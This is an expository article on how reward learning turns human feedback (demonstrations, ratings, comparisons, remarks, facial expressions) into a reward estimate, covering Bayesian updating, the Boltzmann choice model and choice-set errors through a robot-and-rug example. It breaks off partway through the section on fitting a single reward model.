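# How human feedback updates a reward estimate, and how much weight each kind of signal gets

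## Why the reward has to be estimated from people

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that uses evidence from people to work out what they want a machine to do. The evidence can be a demonstration of a task, a choice between two results, a written rule or an involuntary grimace. The field grew out of reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by giving it a numerical reward. Engineers now apply reward learning to robots and to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

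### Basic vocabulary

In reinforcement learning, an agent, which may be a robot or a program, acts in an environment one step at a time. The *state* is the situation at a given step. For a household robot, it includes the robot's position and the layout of the furniture, though the robot's sensors usually capture only part of it. An *action* is what the agent does next. It can be as small as a motor command to one joint or as large as picking up a cup. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) leaves the scale open. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as one crossing of a room or one written answer. A *policy* is the rule that selects an action in each state.

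The *reward function* gives every behaviour a number saying how good it is by the person's lights. Metz and colleagues write it as r(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it as r(ξ), the reward of a whole trajectory ξ. The two notations fit together, because adding up the rewards of the single steps gives a reward for the trajectory:

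r(ξ) = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + …

Some versions give later rewards less weight, which is called discounting. Training then searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Only the reward function distinguishes a good policy from a bad one, so it has to include everything the designer cares about.

In textbook problems the environment supplies the reward, as a video game supplies a score. A living room doesn't, so the learner there has to work with a *reward estimate*, its current guess at the reward function, usually written r̂. A *reward model* is the component that computes this estimate, and is now mostly a neural network that takes in a behaviour and outputs a number. Some training methods don't use a separate reward model. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, briefly covers one of them, *direct preference optimization*, which trains a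 language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

### Why designers often cannot write the reward down

An engineer who wants to train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg needs a reward that is a function of the robot's sensors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses these two examples to show why such a reward is hard to write. No obvious formula turns pixel values and joint angles into a measure of how clean a table is. The engineer can write a rough substitute, such as a reward for having fewer objects on the table, but a robot can score well on that by sweeping the plates onto the floor. Christiano and colleagues warn that simple substitutes often produce behaviour that is optimal for the formula but isn't what the engineer wanted.

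A reward for driving is hard to write for a different reason. Most people could list what matters in a good drive, but Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that it may be hard to write down exactly how these things trade off against each other. The reward would have to specify, for example, how many seconds of delay an extra metre of distance from a cyclist is worth. According to the encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, engineers often work hard to adjust a reward function until the best policy under it is the task they had in mind. An engineer who does this is already comparing behaviour with an unwritten standard and revising a guess at that standard each time the two disagree. Reward learning makes this procedure explicit and uses an algorithm to revise the guess.

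The standard for good language is even harder to express mathematically. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells the person to stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run followed by rest. Most readers will know at once which reply they would prefer, but few could write a function that ranks them.

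Metz and colleagues say that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem itself. They add in a footnote that a true reward function might not exist where the only standard is subjective and possibly inconsistent taste, as in aesthetics. If a person prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no assignment of numbers can reproduce those preferences, so an estimate can only approximate them. Reward learning mostly proceeds as if a true function existed, which is a safer assumption for a task like scrambling eggs than for writing poetry.

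A reward formula that a designer manages to write still has some use. Jeon and colleagues, following earlier work, treat it as evidence about the *intended* reward, just as they treat a demonstration or a comparison.

The usual plan is to collect a modest amount of human feedback, fit a reward estimate to it, and use the estimate to score the agent's behaviour from then on. The two obvious alternatives both have problems. A person could score the behaviour directly throughout training, but Christiano and colleagues reject this because the systems they train need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which would take too much human time. The agent could instead copy a person's behaviour, but this requires someone who can perform the task, and nobody can easily demonstrate how to move a robot that has many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. People can often recognise good behaviour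 that they could not produce. A copied policy also fits the circumstances in which the person acted, whereas a reward function still applies when the furniture moves or the robot changes.

### A short history

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds the best behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) started from behaviour they assumed to be optimal and looked for the reward. Their main difficulty was what they call degeneracy, which means that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. (A function that gives everything the same number makes *every* policy optimal.) They dealt with it by preferring reward functions under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues replaced demonstrations with comparisons. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips,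 each one to two seconds long, and said which was better, typically in three to five seconds. Between thirty minutes and five hours of this was enough for most of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games they tried, with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which they saw no clear way to write a reward by hand. On some tasks, training on human comparisons worked better than training on the real reward. Researchers then applied the method to summarising text and following instructions, and the release of ChatGPT made it famous. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert describes current practice as supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference fine-tuning on human judgements of which answers are better, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Anthropic still uses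 people for this work, and its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the tasks it gives to crowd workers.

### A robot and a rug

Jeon and colleagues illustrate their theory with a small grid on which a path leads to a goal past a rug. A cut-down version is enough to show how an estimate works. A household robot has to cross a living room. Route A goes straight over the rug, and route B goes around it and takes longer. The owner has not said which is better. Two reward functions are in play:

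| | Hypothesis 1: the rug matters | Hypothesis 2: only speed matters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of route A (over the rug) | 0 | 1 |
| Reward of route B (around the rug) | 1 | 0 |
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The owner's reward function measures the robot's success, but the robot starts without that function and has only the table. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, defines the alignment problem as this situation.

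If hypothesis 1 has probability p, the expected reward is p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p for route A and p for route B. The robot does better on route B when p is above 0.5 and on route A when p is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both routes have an expected reward of 0.5. If the robot knew which hypothesis was true, it could always take the right route and collect 1, so at p = 0.5 perfect information about the owner adds half a unit of expected reward per crossing.

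A real owner might care a little about the rug and a little about the delay. Jeon and colleagues allow for that by giving separate weights to avoiding the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. With two hypotheses, though, one number describes the whole estimate, so every change to it is easy to see.

### One best guess or a distribution

A reward estimate can be a single function or, as in the last row of the table, a probability distribution over candidate functions. Christiano and colleagues use a single function, r̂, and adjust it until it predicts the comparisons people have made. Jeon and colleagues state their theory in terms of a distribution, but concede that the full calculation is often intractable. A neural network has far too many possible settings to list and assign a probability to each. Much practical work instead uses an approximation, or the one function under which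 the observed feedback is most probable, called the maximum likelihood estimate.

In the rug example, a learner that has to hold a single reward function could choose one of the two hypotheses arbitrarily, or average them, which gives both routes a reward of 0.5. The average leads to the same behaviour on the next crossing as the distribution does, but it doesn't distinguish an owner who doesn't care which way the robot goes from one who has a preference the robot hasn't learned. Asking the first owner would be pointless, but asking the second would be worth up to half a unit of reward every time the robot crosses the room.

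Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged them to get r̂. The system then asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most. They call this a crude approximation to uncertainty, and in some tasks choosing questions this way made performance worse. Disagreement among a few fitted networks is some evidence that the reward estimate is uncertain, but it is not a reliable probability.

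### Bayes' rule

For a distribution, probability theory fixes how new evidence changes the numbers. In words, Bayes' rule says that the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence is proportional to its probability before, multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis were true. The first factor is the *prior*, the second is the *likelihood*, and the result is the *posterior*. With two hypotheses the rule is easiest to use in odds:

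odds after = odds before × (likelihood under hypothesis 1 ÷ likelihood under hypothesis 2)

In an everyday example, someone wakes up and wonders whether it rained in the night. At this time of year it rains on one night in four, so the odds of rain are 1 to 3. The pavement outside is wet. The pavement is wet after 90% of rainy nights and 15% of dry ones, because a street-cleaning lorry sometimes passes. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.15 = 6. Multiplying the odds by 6 gives 6 to 3, or 2 to 1, so the probability of rain rises from 0.25 to about 0.67.

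How far the odds move depends only on the ratio. Even striking evidence leaves them unchanged if it is equally probable under both hypotheses, because the ratio is then 1. If the lorry came every night, and both it and rain always soaked the street, wet pavement would not help show whether it had rained. A hypothesis that starts at probability zero stays there, since zero times anything is zero, so an owner whose wish is missing from the list of candidates cannot add it by giving more feedback.

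The robot's odds start at 1 to 1, so the odds after one signal equal that signal's likelihood ratio. The hard part is finding that ratio. A weather record can supply the figures for wet pavements, but the figures for the rug depend on how often an owner who cares about the rug would walk around it, and how often an owner who cares only about speed would do the same. Bayes' rule doesn't supply those figures, so they have to come from a model of how people behave when they instruct, judge, describe, or react without meaning to teach (the four kinds of intent that Metz and colleagues distinguish). For example, an owner might walk the route herself, give the robot's last crossing two stars out of five, mention that the rug is an heirloom, or frown as the wheels go over the fringe. The model determines how far each of these signals should move the two probabilities from 0.5.

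## From a raw signal to a target, a value and a context

The robot receives the owner's star rating as a tap on a screen, her remark about the heirloom as a few seconds of sound, and her frown as a series of camera frames. The learner can't update a reward estimate directly from any of these, so it first has to work out which behaviour a signal was about and how good or bad the signal suggests that behaviour is. Metz, Lindner and colleagues formalise this step in their 2024 framework and define each kind of intent by what the step produces.

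### The parts of the translation

They begin with a *measurement*, m, the raw record of what the person did. It is a list of variables because an interface can record several things at once, such as the star the owner tapped, how long she took and whether she was facing the robot. Some of these variables capture the feedback itself, and others describe the circumstances, which Metz, Lindner and colleagues call the *feedback state*. This covers the state of the human (such as the owner's tiredness), the interface (such as the five-point scale) and the learner (such as the robot's current policy).

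The *target* is the behaviour, or the features of behaviour, that the feedback is about. It can be as small as one action in one state, such as putting down an object, or as large as cleaning a whole room. At the extreme, it is the set of all possible trajectories. The *feedback value* is what the person's signal assigns to the target. It is a number in the range of the reward function for a single target, or a relation (better, worse or equal) for a comparison between two targets.

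The *translation function*, φ, is the procedure that gets from one to the other:

φ(m) = (target, feedback value)

A star rating needs almost no processing by φ, and Metz, Lindner and colleagues note that most machine learning work assumes this easy case, in which φ returns its input unchanged. Speech needs more processing. Their simplest example is a sentiment classifier, a program that labels an utterance as negative, neutral or positive and so turns it into −1, 0 or +1. This translation is crude, because a sentence like "Go round the rug next time" is neutral in tone and could well get a 0, although it contains a complete instruction.

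Finding the target can be harder than finding the value, because people react late. By the time the owner frowns, the robot may have moved on by a step or two. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Li, 2024) describes this problem for agents that act frequently and lists two remedies. A designer can set a delay parameter to credit feedback to whatever the agent was doing that long ago, or estimate the delay with a probability distribution. With a distribution, a frown can count partly against the step half a second earlier and partly against the step before it.

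The translation function also turns the measurements of the circumstances into a second output, the *context encoding* C. A designer can use C to train separate reward models for different groups of users or feed it into a single model as an extra input.

### One crossing, four intentions

Metz, Lindner and colleagues define the four kinds of intent as follows:

- *Evaluative* feedback yields a target and a feedback value.
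- *Instructive* feedback yields a target made up of the person's own actions, with a feedback value above 0 and at most 1.
- *Descriptive* feedback yields a feedback value for a set of features.
- *Unintentional* feedback yields targets with feedback values, together with the context encoding C.

Suppose the household robot carries a mug from the kitchen to the desk by route A. In the doorway (s₀) it drives forward (a₀). At the edge of the rug (s₁) it drives on (a₁), and its wheels catch the fringe. On the rug (s₂) it keeps going (a₂) until it reaches the desk. The table shows four ways the owner might respond, with invented values on a scale from −1 to 1.

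| What the owner does | Target | Feedback value | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps two stars out of five | The whole crossing: (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) | −0.5 | The app prompted her, and she saw only the second half of the crossing |
| Takes the robot back to the doorway and steers it round the rug | Her own route: (s₀, a₀ᴴ), (s₁ᴴ, a₁ᴴ), … | 1 | She had just watched the wheels catch the fringe |
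| Says that wheels don't belong on old rugs | The feature "wheels on an old rug", in any room | −1 | She was speaking to the robot and not to a guest |
| Frowns | The step onto the rug: (s₁, a₁) | −0.4 | She was facing the robot, but she was also on the phone |

φ converts the owner's 2-star rating to a value by subtracting 3, the middle of the scale, and halving the result, which gives −0.5. Because the target is the whole crossing, the pair doesn't show which step lowered the rating. The owner could have been more precise by marking only a₁ as bad, if the app had allowed it.

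When the owner steers the robot, the target consists of her actions rather than the robot's (the superscript H stands for human). She gives no number. The value of 1 comes from assuming that her route is optimal, and a designer who thinks she may have taken a corner badly can assign less. Her route is not a direct judgement of route A unless the learner treats it as a correction. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same lead author, defines a demonstration as independent of any particular trajectory, and a correction as a change to a particular stretch of behaviour, with the changed version ranked above the original. If the owner is correcting the robot, the learner also finds out that she prefers route B to the crossing she has just watched.

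Her remark about old rugs applies more widely than the other three signals because its target is a feature. It also lowers the estimate for crossing the hall, where the robot has never been but there is another old rug. Metz, Lindner and colleagues expect feature-level feedback to generalise more broadly for this reason. They suggest it may therefore change the reward model more than advice about a single step, but they don't test this.

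The frown is the only case in which C is part of the definition. Its meaning depends heavily on the circumstances, since the owner may be frowning at what she hears on the phone. Metz, Lindner and colleagues leave C out of the formula for evaluative and other feedback for simplicity, but they note that such feedback can contribute to C too, so the table gives a context in every row. Actions can also give unintentional feedback. If the owner straightens the fringe afterwards, she is looking after her rug, not teaching the robot, but the robot can still learn something from it.

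To use the right case, the robot has to know what the owner intended, and the measurement doesn't include that. A well-designed interface can establish the intention in advance, because a row of stars is for judging and a steering handle is for showing. Unrestricted speech is harder to classify. "You went over the rug again" might be a complaint, a request to go round, or a report to someone who is checking the robot's navigation. The definition covers what to extract once the intention is known, but not how to recognise it.

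### Intention is separate from form

Metz, Lindner and colleagues treat the *form* of feedback as a separate dimension from its intent. Feedback is explicit in form when φ can use the measurement more or less as is, as with a button or a slider. It is implicit when a statistical model has to interpret the measurement first. They write this model as φ_θ, where θ are the parameters learned in training.

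This usage is confusing because it treats speech as implicit, while in ordinary English telling someone what you want is about as explicit as you can be. A spoken correction is implicit but intended, a grimace is implicit and not intended as a lesson, and a star rating is explicit and intended. No feedback is explicit but unintended, because this definition makes all unintentional feedback implicit.

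By the formula, a button press that nobody meant as feedback is implicit, even though it leaves a clean record with an exact time. Suppose the owner pauses the robot so that she can hear the phone. The record of her press contains no feedback value, so getting one requires a model of why people press pause.

The framework's formula is a better guide than its wording. Metz, Lindner and colleagues introduce form as whether the person gives feedback deliberately, which would make it nearly the same as intent. But they class a spoken correction as implicit even though it is obviously deliberate, so their examples fit only if form is about whether the measurement needs interpreting.

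Li divides methods by form alone. Explicit methods give the agent clear numerical feedback, while implicit methods let people use language, gestures or facial expressions. Numbers are easy for the agent to process but tiring for people to supply over a long training run, whereas natural interaction shifts the effort to the agent. Li describes one system in which researchers labelled facial expressions in advance, with 1 for happy and 0 or −1 for sad. This mapping doesn't distinguish a smile at the robot from a smile at a text message, so a designer still has to find the feedback's target and decide whether the person was responding to the robot at all.

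### Feedback that the owner volunteers

The owner tapped two stars because the app prompted her, but she could have opened the app unasked. Metz, Lindner and colleagues call solicited feedback reactive and volunteered feedback proactive. They describe the difference using the *target distribution*, which gives the probability that each behaviour becomes the target of feedback. When the system requests feedback, this distribution is known because the system's designer chose it. In their simulated experiments, for example, Metz and colleagues drew stretches of behaviour from agents at 20 different stages of training and left out comparisons between stretches with nearly equal rewards. When a person volunteers feedback, she chooses the target, and the distribution is unknown to the system.

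A robot that treats unprompted complaints as a fair sample of its work can badly overestimate how often it annoys its owner. Suppose 20 out of every 100 crossings annoy her. She complains unprompted about roughly half of those, or 10, and about one in twenty of the other 80, or 4. Of the 14 crossings she complains about, 10 annoyed her, or 71%. If the robot generalizes from those 14, it will conclude that it annoys her on most crossings, when the true figure is 20%.

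Her silence is informative too. She says nothing after 86 crossings, and 10 of those annoyed her, so a silent crossing has about a 12% chance of having annoyed her, compared with 20% before the robot noticed the silence. Metz, Lindner and colleagues suggest reading silence as tacit agreement in some settings, and weighting the feedback that does arrive accordingly. Here silence is only weak evidence of agreement, because the owner lets half of her annoyances pass. It would be much stronger evidence if she complained about nearly all of them, and no evidence if she had been out of the house. The robot therefore needs to know how often she complains when annoyed, and whether she was home, before it can interpret her silence.

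The same reasoning applies to the optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers. Most people ignore them most of the time, so Metz, Lindner and colleagues argue that a click is stronger evidence of a very positive or very negative reaction than the same answer to a direct question would be.

Unprompted feedback also shows what a person pays attention to. If an owner brings up the rug when she could have mentioned the robot's speed, its noise or the tea it spilled, she shows that the rug matters to her, even before the robot works out whether she was pleased. A prompt about the rug would not have revealed this, because the designer would have chosen the topic.

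### How well the definition holds up

Metz, Lindner and colleagues built the framework from a survey of 141 papers, revising it as they went. Their tables run from a 1996 paper on agents that take advice to work published in 2024, and sort each entry by intent, form and seven other dimensions. The survey is good evidence that the categories can accommodate the techniques researchers have published. It is much weaker evidence that they cover the ways people give feedback, because its review of established feedback types is limited to those that algorithms can already exploit and is likely to miss the rest. Metz, Lindner and colleagues call the four intentions exhaustive for interaction between humans and AI, but a survey of this kind can't establish that. They are more cautious in their discussion, where they accept that other ways of dividing up the subject may suit other uses, and call for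 experiments with people from diverse backgrounds.

One of their own examples fits the scheme poorly. A person tells the robot that her eyesight is bad and that she may have trouble telling small objects apart. She clearly means to communicate, but her remark is not about any behaviour and makes nothing look better or worse. Elsewhere in the framework, they classify this as *meta-level* feedback, which φ turns into context only. None of the four cases of intent produces context alone, since each includes a target and a feedback value.

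Corrections are also hard to classify. They count as instructive feedback, so their value should be a number between 0 and 1. But they also count as relative feedback, because they refer to something the robot has just done, and the value of relative feedback is an ordering. The formulas don't show which of the two a learner should store.

The more serious difficulty is that the number attached to an instruction has two possible meanings, which can move the reward estimate in opposite directions. Metz, Lindner and colleagues define feedback values as lying in the range of the reward function, so a value of 0.6 ought to mean a moderately good route. But they also allow a value below 1 to express confidence, so 0.6 could mean a route that is probably the best one. Suppose the robot currently puts the reward of a route at 0.9, and the owner demonstrates that route with a value of 0.6. The estimate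 should fall if 0.6 is the size of the reward, but rise a little if it is the robot's confidence that the route deserves a 1. A learner therefore needs separate numbers for how good the behaviour is and how far to trust the signal.

Only instructions get this scale of optimality. A two-star rating produces the same target and the same feedback value whether the owner watched closely or was half asleep. The full framework can represent this difference through the context encoding. It includes interfaces on which people report how sure they are, and questions that test a labeller's knowledge, so that an expert's answer to a hard question can count for more than a layperson's. But the definition of intent doesn't include a number for how much a rating or a description should count.

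The values are also on different scales. Metz and colleagues use ratings from 1 to 10 in their experiments, so a rating of 1 is the worst possible, while an instruction with a value of 1 is optimal. A system that collects both has to convert between them, but the definition doesn't include a conversion rule.

Metz, Lindner and colleagues present their four cases as a way to update knowledge about the reward, but their formulas end with the output of φ. They don't specify how far a rating of −0.5 should lower the estimate for route A, or whether a second identical rating should lower it by the same amount. To train reward models, Metz and colleagues had to add a rule for each type of feedback. For ratings and descriptions, training reduces the squared difference between the predicted reward and the feedback value. For comparisons and corrections, it raises the probability that the model assigns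 to the ordering the person gave. For demonstrations, it discards the value between 0 and 1 and only trains the model to rank the demonstrated behaviour above random behaviour.

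## How a piece of feedback changes the reward estimate

Jeon and colleagues propose one rule to replace these separate ones, which they call *reward-rational choice*. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from several options, where the person is more likely to pick an option the higher it scores on her own reward function. This gives the likelihood used in Bayes' rule.

### The choice probability

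The *choice set* contains the options the person chose from. When an app shows the owner two crossings and asks which is better, the choice set is explicit and has two members. When she steers the robot herself, the designer has to assume a choice set, usually every route she could have steered. This implicit choice set can include far more options than a screen could show, but the designer may assume the wrong one.

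The *grounding function*, ψ, maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. The model needs ψ because a reward function can score behaviour but not a sentence or a button press. For a demonstrated route, ψ returns the route itself. The instruction "Avoid the rug" maps to all the routes that stay off the rug, each equally likely, so its reward is their average reward. Unlike the translation function φ, which applies only to what the person did, ψ must also cover the options she didn't choose.

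The probability that she picks option c* is then

P(c* | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) ÷ Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

where the sum runs over every option c in the choice set. Each option gets a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, and its probability is its share of the total weight. The *rationality coefficient*, β, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Economists and psychologists have long used this formula, and roboticists usually call it the Boltzmann model. Bayes' rule turns it into an update:

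P(r | c*) ∝ P(c* | r) · P(r)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total over all candidate reward functions makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the owner steers the robot along route B, around the rug, and the choice set contains only routes A and B. If the rug matters to her (hypothesis 1), B is worth 1 and A is worth 0, so she picks B with probability exp(β) ÷ (exp(β) + 1). If only speed matters (hypothesis 2), the rewards are swapped and the probability is 1 ÷ (exp(β) + 1). The odds started at 1 to 1, so multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, exp(β), makes them exp(β) to 1 in favor of hypothesis 1.

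| β | Probability of choosing B if the rug matters | Probability of choosing B if only speed matters | Probability of hypothesis 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Grows without limit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

(The second and last columns match only because the two hypotheses start out equally probable and have mirror-image rewards.)

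At β = 0 the owner chooses at random, so her choice carries no information. In this example, one choice at β = 3 moves the odds exactly as far as three independent choices at β = 1. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes how to infer the intended reward from one that a designer has written. It notes a similar effect under one of its approximations, where more trust in the designer's skill has the same effect as more demonstrations.

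A choice between two routes depends only on the product of β and the difference in reward. An owner with β = 3 and a reward difference of 1 behaves exactly like an owner with β = 1 and a reward difference of 3. Her choices alone therefore can't show whether she chooses carefully or cares a lot about which route is taken, so estimating β requires a further assumption or other evidence.

### Why the probability is exponential

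Many other formulas would also make better options more likely. Jeon and colleagues justify this one with Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, or settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. In their model, such a person's average reward is ε below the best available.

With two routes worth 1 and 0, the average shortfall ε determines how often she takes each one. If ε is 0.27, she takes the worse route 27% of the time, which corresponds to β = 1. Now suppose there are three routes, with B and C both worth 1 and A worth 0. The same shortfall still means that she takes A 27% of the time, but it doesn't determine how she divides the other crossings between B and C. Jeon and colleagues choose the distribution with the greatest *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, because any other would build in information that the designer doesn't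 have. That distribution gives B and C 36.5% each.

In general, the problem is to maximise −Σ p(c) log p(c) while holding the average reward at the best available minus ε. In the solution, log p(c) equals β · r(ψ(c)) plus a constant, which is the exponential formula, and β is the multiplier that enforces the condition on average reward. A larger ε gives a smaller β. As ε approaches 0, β grows without limit, and when ε equals the loss from picking at random, β is 0. An ε above that makes β negative, which describes someone who tends to choose badly. The β that corresponds to a given ε depends on the choice set and reward function. For example, an ε of 0.27 corresponds to β = 1 with two routes, but to β = 0.31 with three.

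The argument shows that the formula is the guess that assumes the least if we know only the person's average shortfall. It isn't evidence that people's mistakes actually follow the formula.

### The limit in which feedback becomes a constraint

As β grows, the probability of any option that falls short of the best shrinks towards zero. In the limit, the choice eliminates every reward function under which some other option would have been better:

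r(ψ(c*)) ≥ r(ψ(c)) for every option c in the choice set

The remaining candidates keep their relative probabilities, except for adjustments for ties. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin et al., 2026) uses this limit to put demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops in the same form. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each preference becomes a linear inequality on the weights.

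Suppose the robot loses w₁ of reward for every metre of rug it crosses and w₂ for every second it takes. Route A crosses 3 metres of rug in 10 seconds, and route B avoids the rug but takes 16 seconds. If an infallible owner picks B, then 3w₁ ≥ 6w₂, so avoiding a metre of rug is worth at least two seconds to her. If she later accepts the same 3 metres of rug to avoid a 30-second detour, then 3w₁ ≤ 30w₂, which narrows the range to between two and ten seconds per metre.

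Larian and colleagues measured how much of the space of weights is left after feedback in a simulated task. With five pieces of feedback of a single type, demonstrations left the smallest region, because each one implies that the chosen action beats all the alternatives, while a comparison gives only one inequality. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region instead, because they can rank any two trajectories.

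A learner may not need to narrow the candidates to a single set of reward weights. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They began with 1,371 candidate sets of weights and applied a hand-written reward, one improved trajectory and one comparison as constraints. Several candidates remained, but they all produced equivalent behaviour in the two training and two test environments.

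A hard constraint is dangerous because it is permanent. Suppose the owner is distracted one evening and steers over the rug when the detour would have added only 3 seconds. This implies that a metre of rug is worth at most one second, which contradicts the earlier minimum of two, so no weights fit all her choices. With a finite β, the same lapse would lower the estimate without ruling out any weights.

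Perfect choices also carry less information about *how much* better an option is. At a known β of 1, an owner who picks B on 73% of crossings must value it about 1 unit above A, and one who picks it on 95% must value it about 3 units above. If both owners were infallible, they would pick B every time, and their choices wouldn't show which of them values it more. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that comparisons with Boltzmann noise reveal the sizes of reward differences, while noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the options. Noise helps in this way only if the error rate depends on the size of the difference. If people pressed the wrong button 10% of the time, they would choose B on 90% of crossings whether the difference was large or small.

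### The options she didn't choose

The likelihood depends on every option in the denominator. Add a route C that also avoids the rug, perhaps by passing on its other side, so that it is worth 1 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2. The owner again picks B, at β = 1:

- If the rug matters, the probability of B is e ÷ (e + e + 1) = 0.42.
- If only speed matters, it is 1 ÷ (1 + 1 + e) = 0.21.

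The likelihood ratio is now 1.99, and the probability of hypothesis 1 ends at 0.67 instead of 0.73. The owner chose B in both cases, but under hypothesis 1 that choice is now less likely because another option is equally good. The choice is therefore weaker evidence for hypothesis 1.

Spreading the probability over B and C is reasonable if they are really different routes. But if they differ by a few centimetres, most people would regard them as the same route, and listing it twice should not affect the estimate. The formula treats both cases the same way. Under hypothesis 1, adding C raises the probability that the owner avoids the rug from 0.73 to 0.84, only because the list now contains two ways of doing so.

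*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this prediction by asking 80 participants recruited online to choose a path around an obstacle. One group saw one good path on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% chose the left. Another group of 37 saw two extra paths on the right that closely resembled the original right-hand path. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann formula predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did.

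Bobu and colleagues propose an alternative that divides each option's weight by a measure of how many similar options surround it. Their formula predicted 47.5%, which was not statistically significantly different from the observed 41%. Because the experiment had only 37 people, it is better evidence against the standard formula than for theirs. In the rug example, if B and C count as exact duplicates, the correction halves the weight of each and returns the probability of hypothesis 1 to 0.73.

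The same problem arises with language models. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of a person choosing between the messages "dog" and "cat". Adding "feline" should not make her less likely to choose "dog", but the standard models of human choice imply that it does. They assume *independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options doesn't depend on what else is available. The paper argues that reward estimates built on this assumption can give a language model an incentive to produce undesirable messages.

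A learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Likewise, if a chair had blocked route B, the owner would have taken A under either hypothesis, so the estimate should stay at 0.5. A robot that didn't know about the chair would lower it to 0.27 at β = 1.

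Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grid worlds containing lava. In each run they measured how much less reward a robot earned with the wrong choice set than with the right one. The median loss in reward was zero for every kind of error they tested, because the mistaken belief usually led to equally good behaviour. But the average loss was 2.06, and the worst was 24.7, for one kind of error, in which the robot's set included a better option than any the person had but left out some of her real options. The average loss was 0.23 when the robot's set also included a better option but left out none of hers.

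The worst failures occurred when the person's choice was the best she could do but the worst of the options the robot assumed she had. Suppose the owner took route A because it was gentler on the rug than her only alternative, which was to drag the robot along the rug's whole length. A robot that assumes she could have taken route B will treat her choice as evidence that she doesn't mind it driving on the rug, when in fact she does.

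Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large choice set, since this makes that reversal less likely. It doesn't prevent the peanut error, which occurs because the robot assumes the shopper considered more options than they did. In another of their simulations, a person considered only paths that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed they had also considered paths that ended elsewhere, which reduced the reward by 0.67. Some errors are easy to detect. If the person does something outside the robot's choice set, the set must be wrong, and the robot can fall back on a safe default.

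### Several signals

Jeon and colleagues extend the formula to any number of signals by multiplying their likelihoods:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r, β₁) × P(c₂ | r, β₂) × … × P(cₙ | r, βₙ)

Each signal has its own choice set, grounding and β. A demonstration that takes effort might get a high β, while a passing facial expression might get a low one.

Suppose the owner demonstrates route B with β = 3, and later smiles as the robot takes route A. The robot reads the smile as a choice of A over B with β = 0.5. The demonstration multiplies the odds of hypothesis 1 by exp(3), or about 20, which raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.95. The smile multiplies the odds by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. The final odds are exp(2.5), or about 12 to 1, which is a probability of 0.92, so the estimate still strongly favours route B. The result would be the same if the smile came first.

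Multiplying is valid only if the signals are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the reward function is fixed, one signal doesn't change the probability of another. Three smiles at one joke on the phone aren't conditionally independent, because the joke caused all three. A robot that counts them as three separate choices of A subtracts 1.5 from the exponent and ends at 0.82 instead of 0.92.

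Corrections also often depend on each other, because people respond to the result of their last attempt. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, asked ten people to correct a robot arm by hand in three tasks. One version of their learner treated the corrections as independent. The other scored the whole sequence together and assumed that people prefer each correction to stay close to the one before. The second version estimated the reward more accurately, by a statistically significant margin. The study was small, and eight of the ten participants had used robots before, but it suggests that independence can be a poor assumption even with only one kind of feedback.

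### Fitting one reward model instead

When the estimate is a single function r̂ computed by a neural network, training on a choice of B over A adjusts the network's parameters so that the choice becomes more probable. With only two options, the choice probability reduces to

P(B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β · (r̂(B) − r̂(A))))

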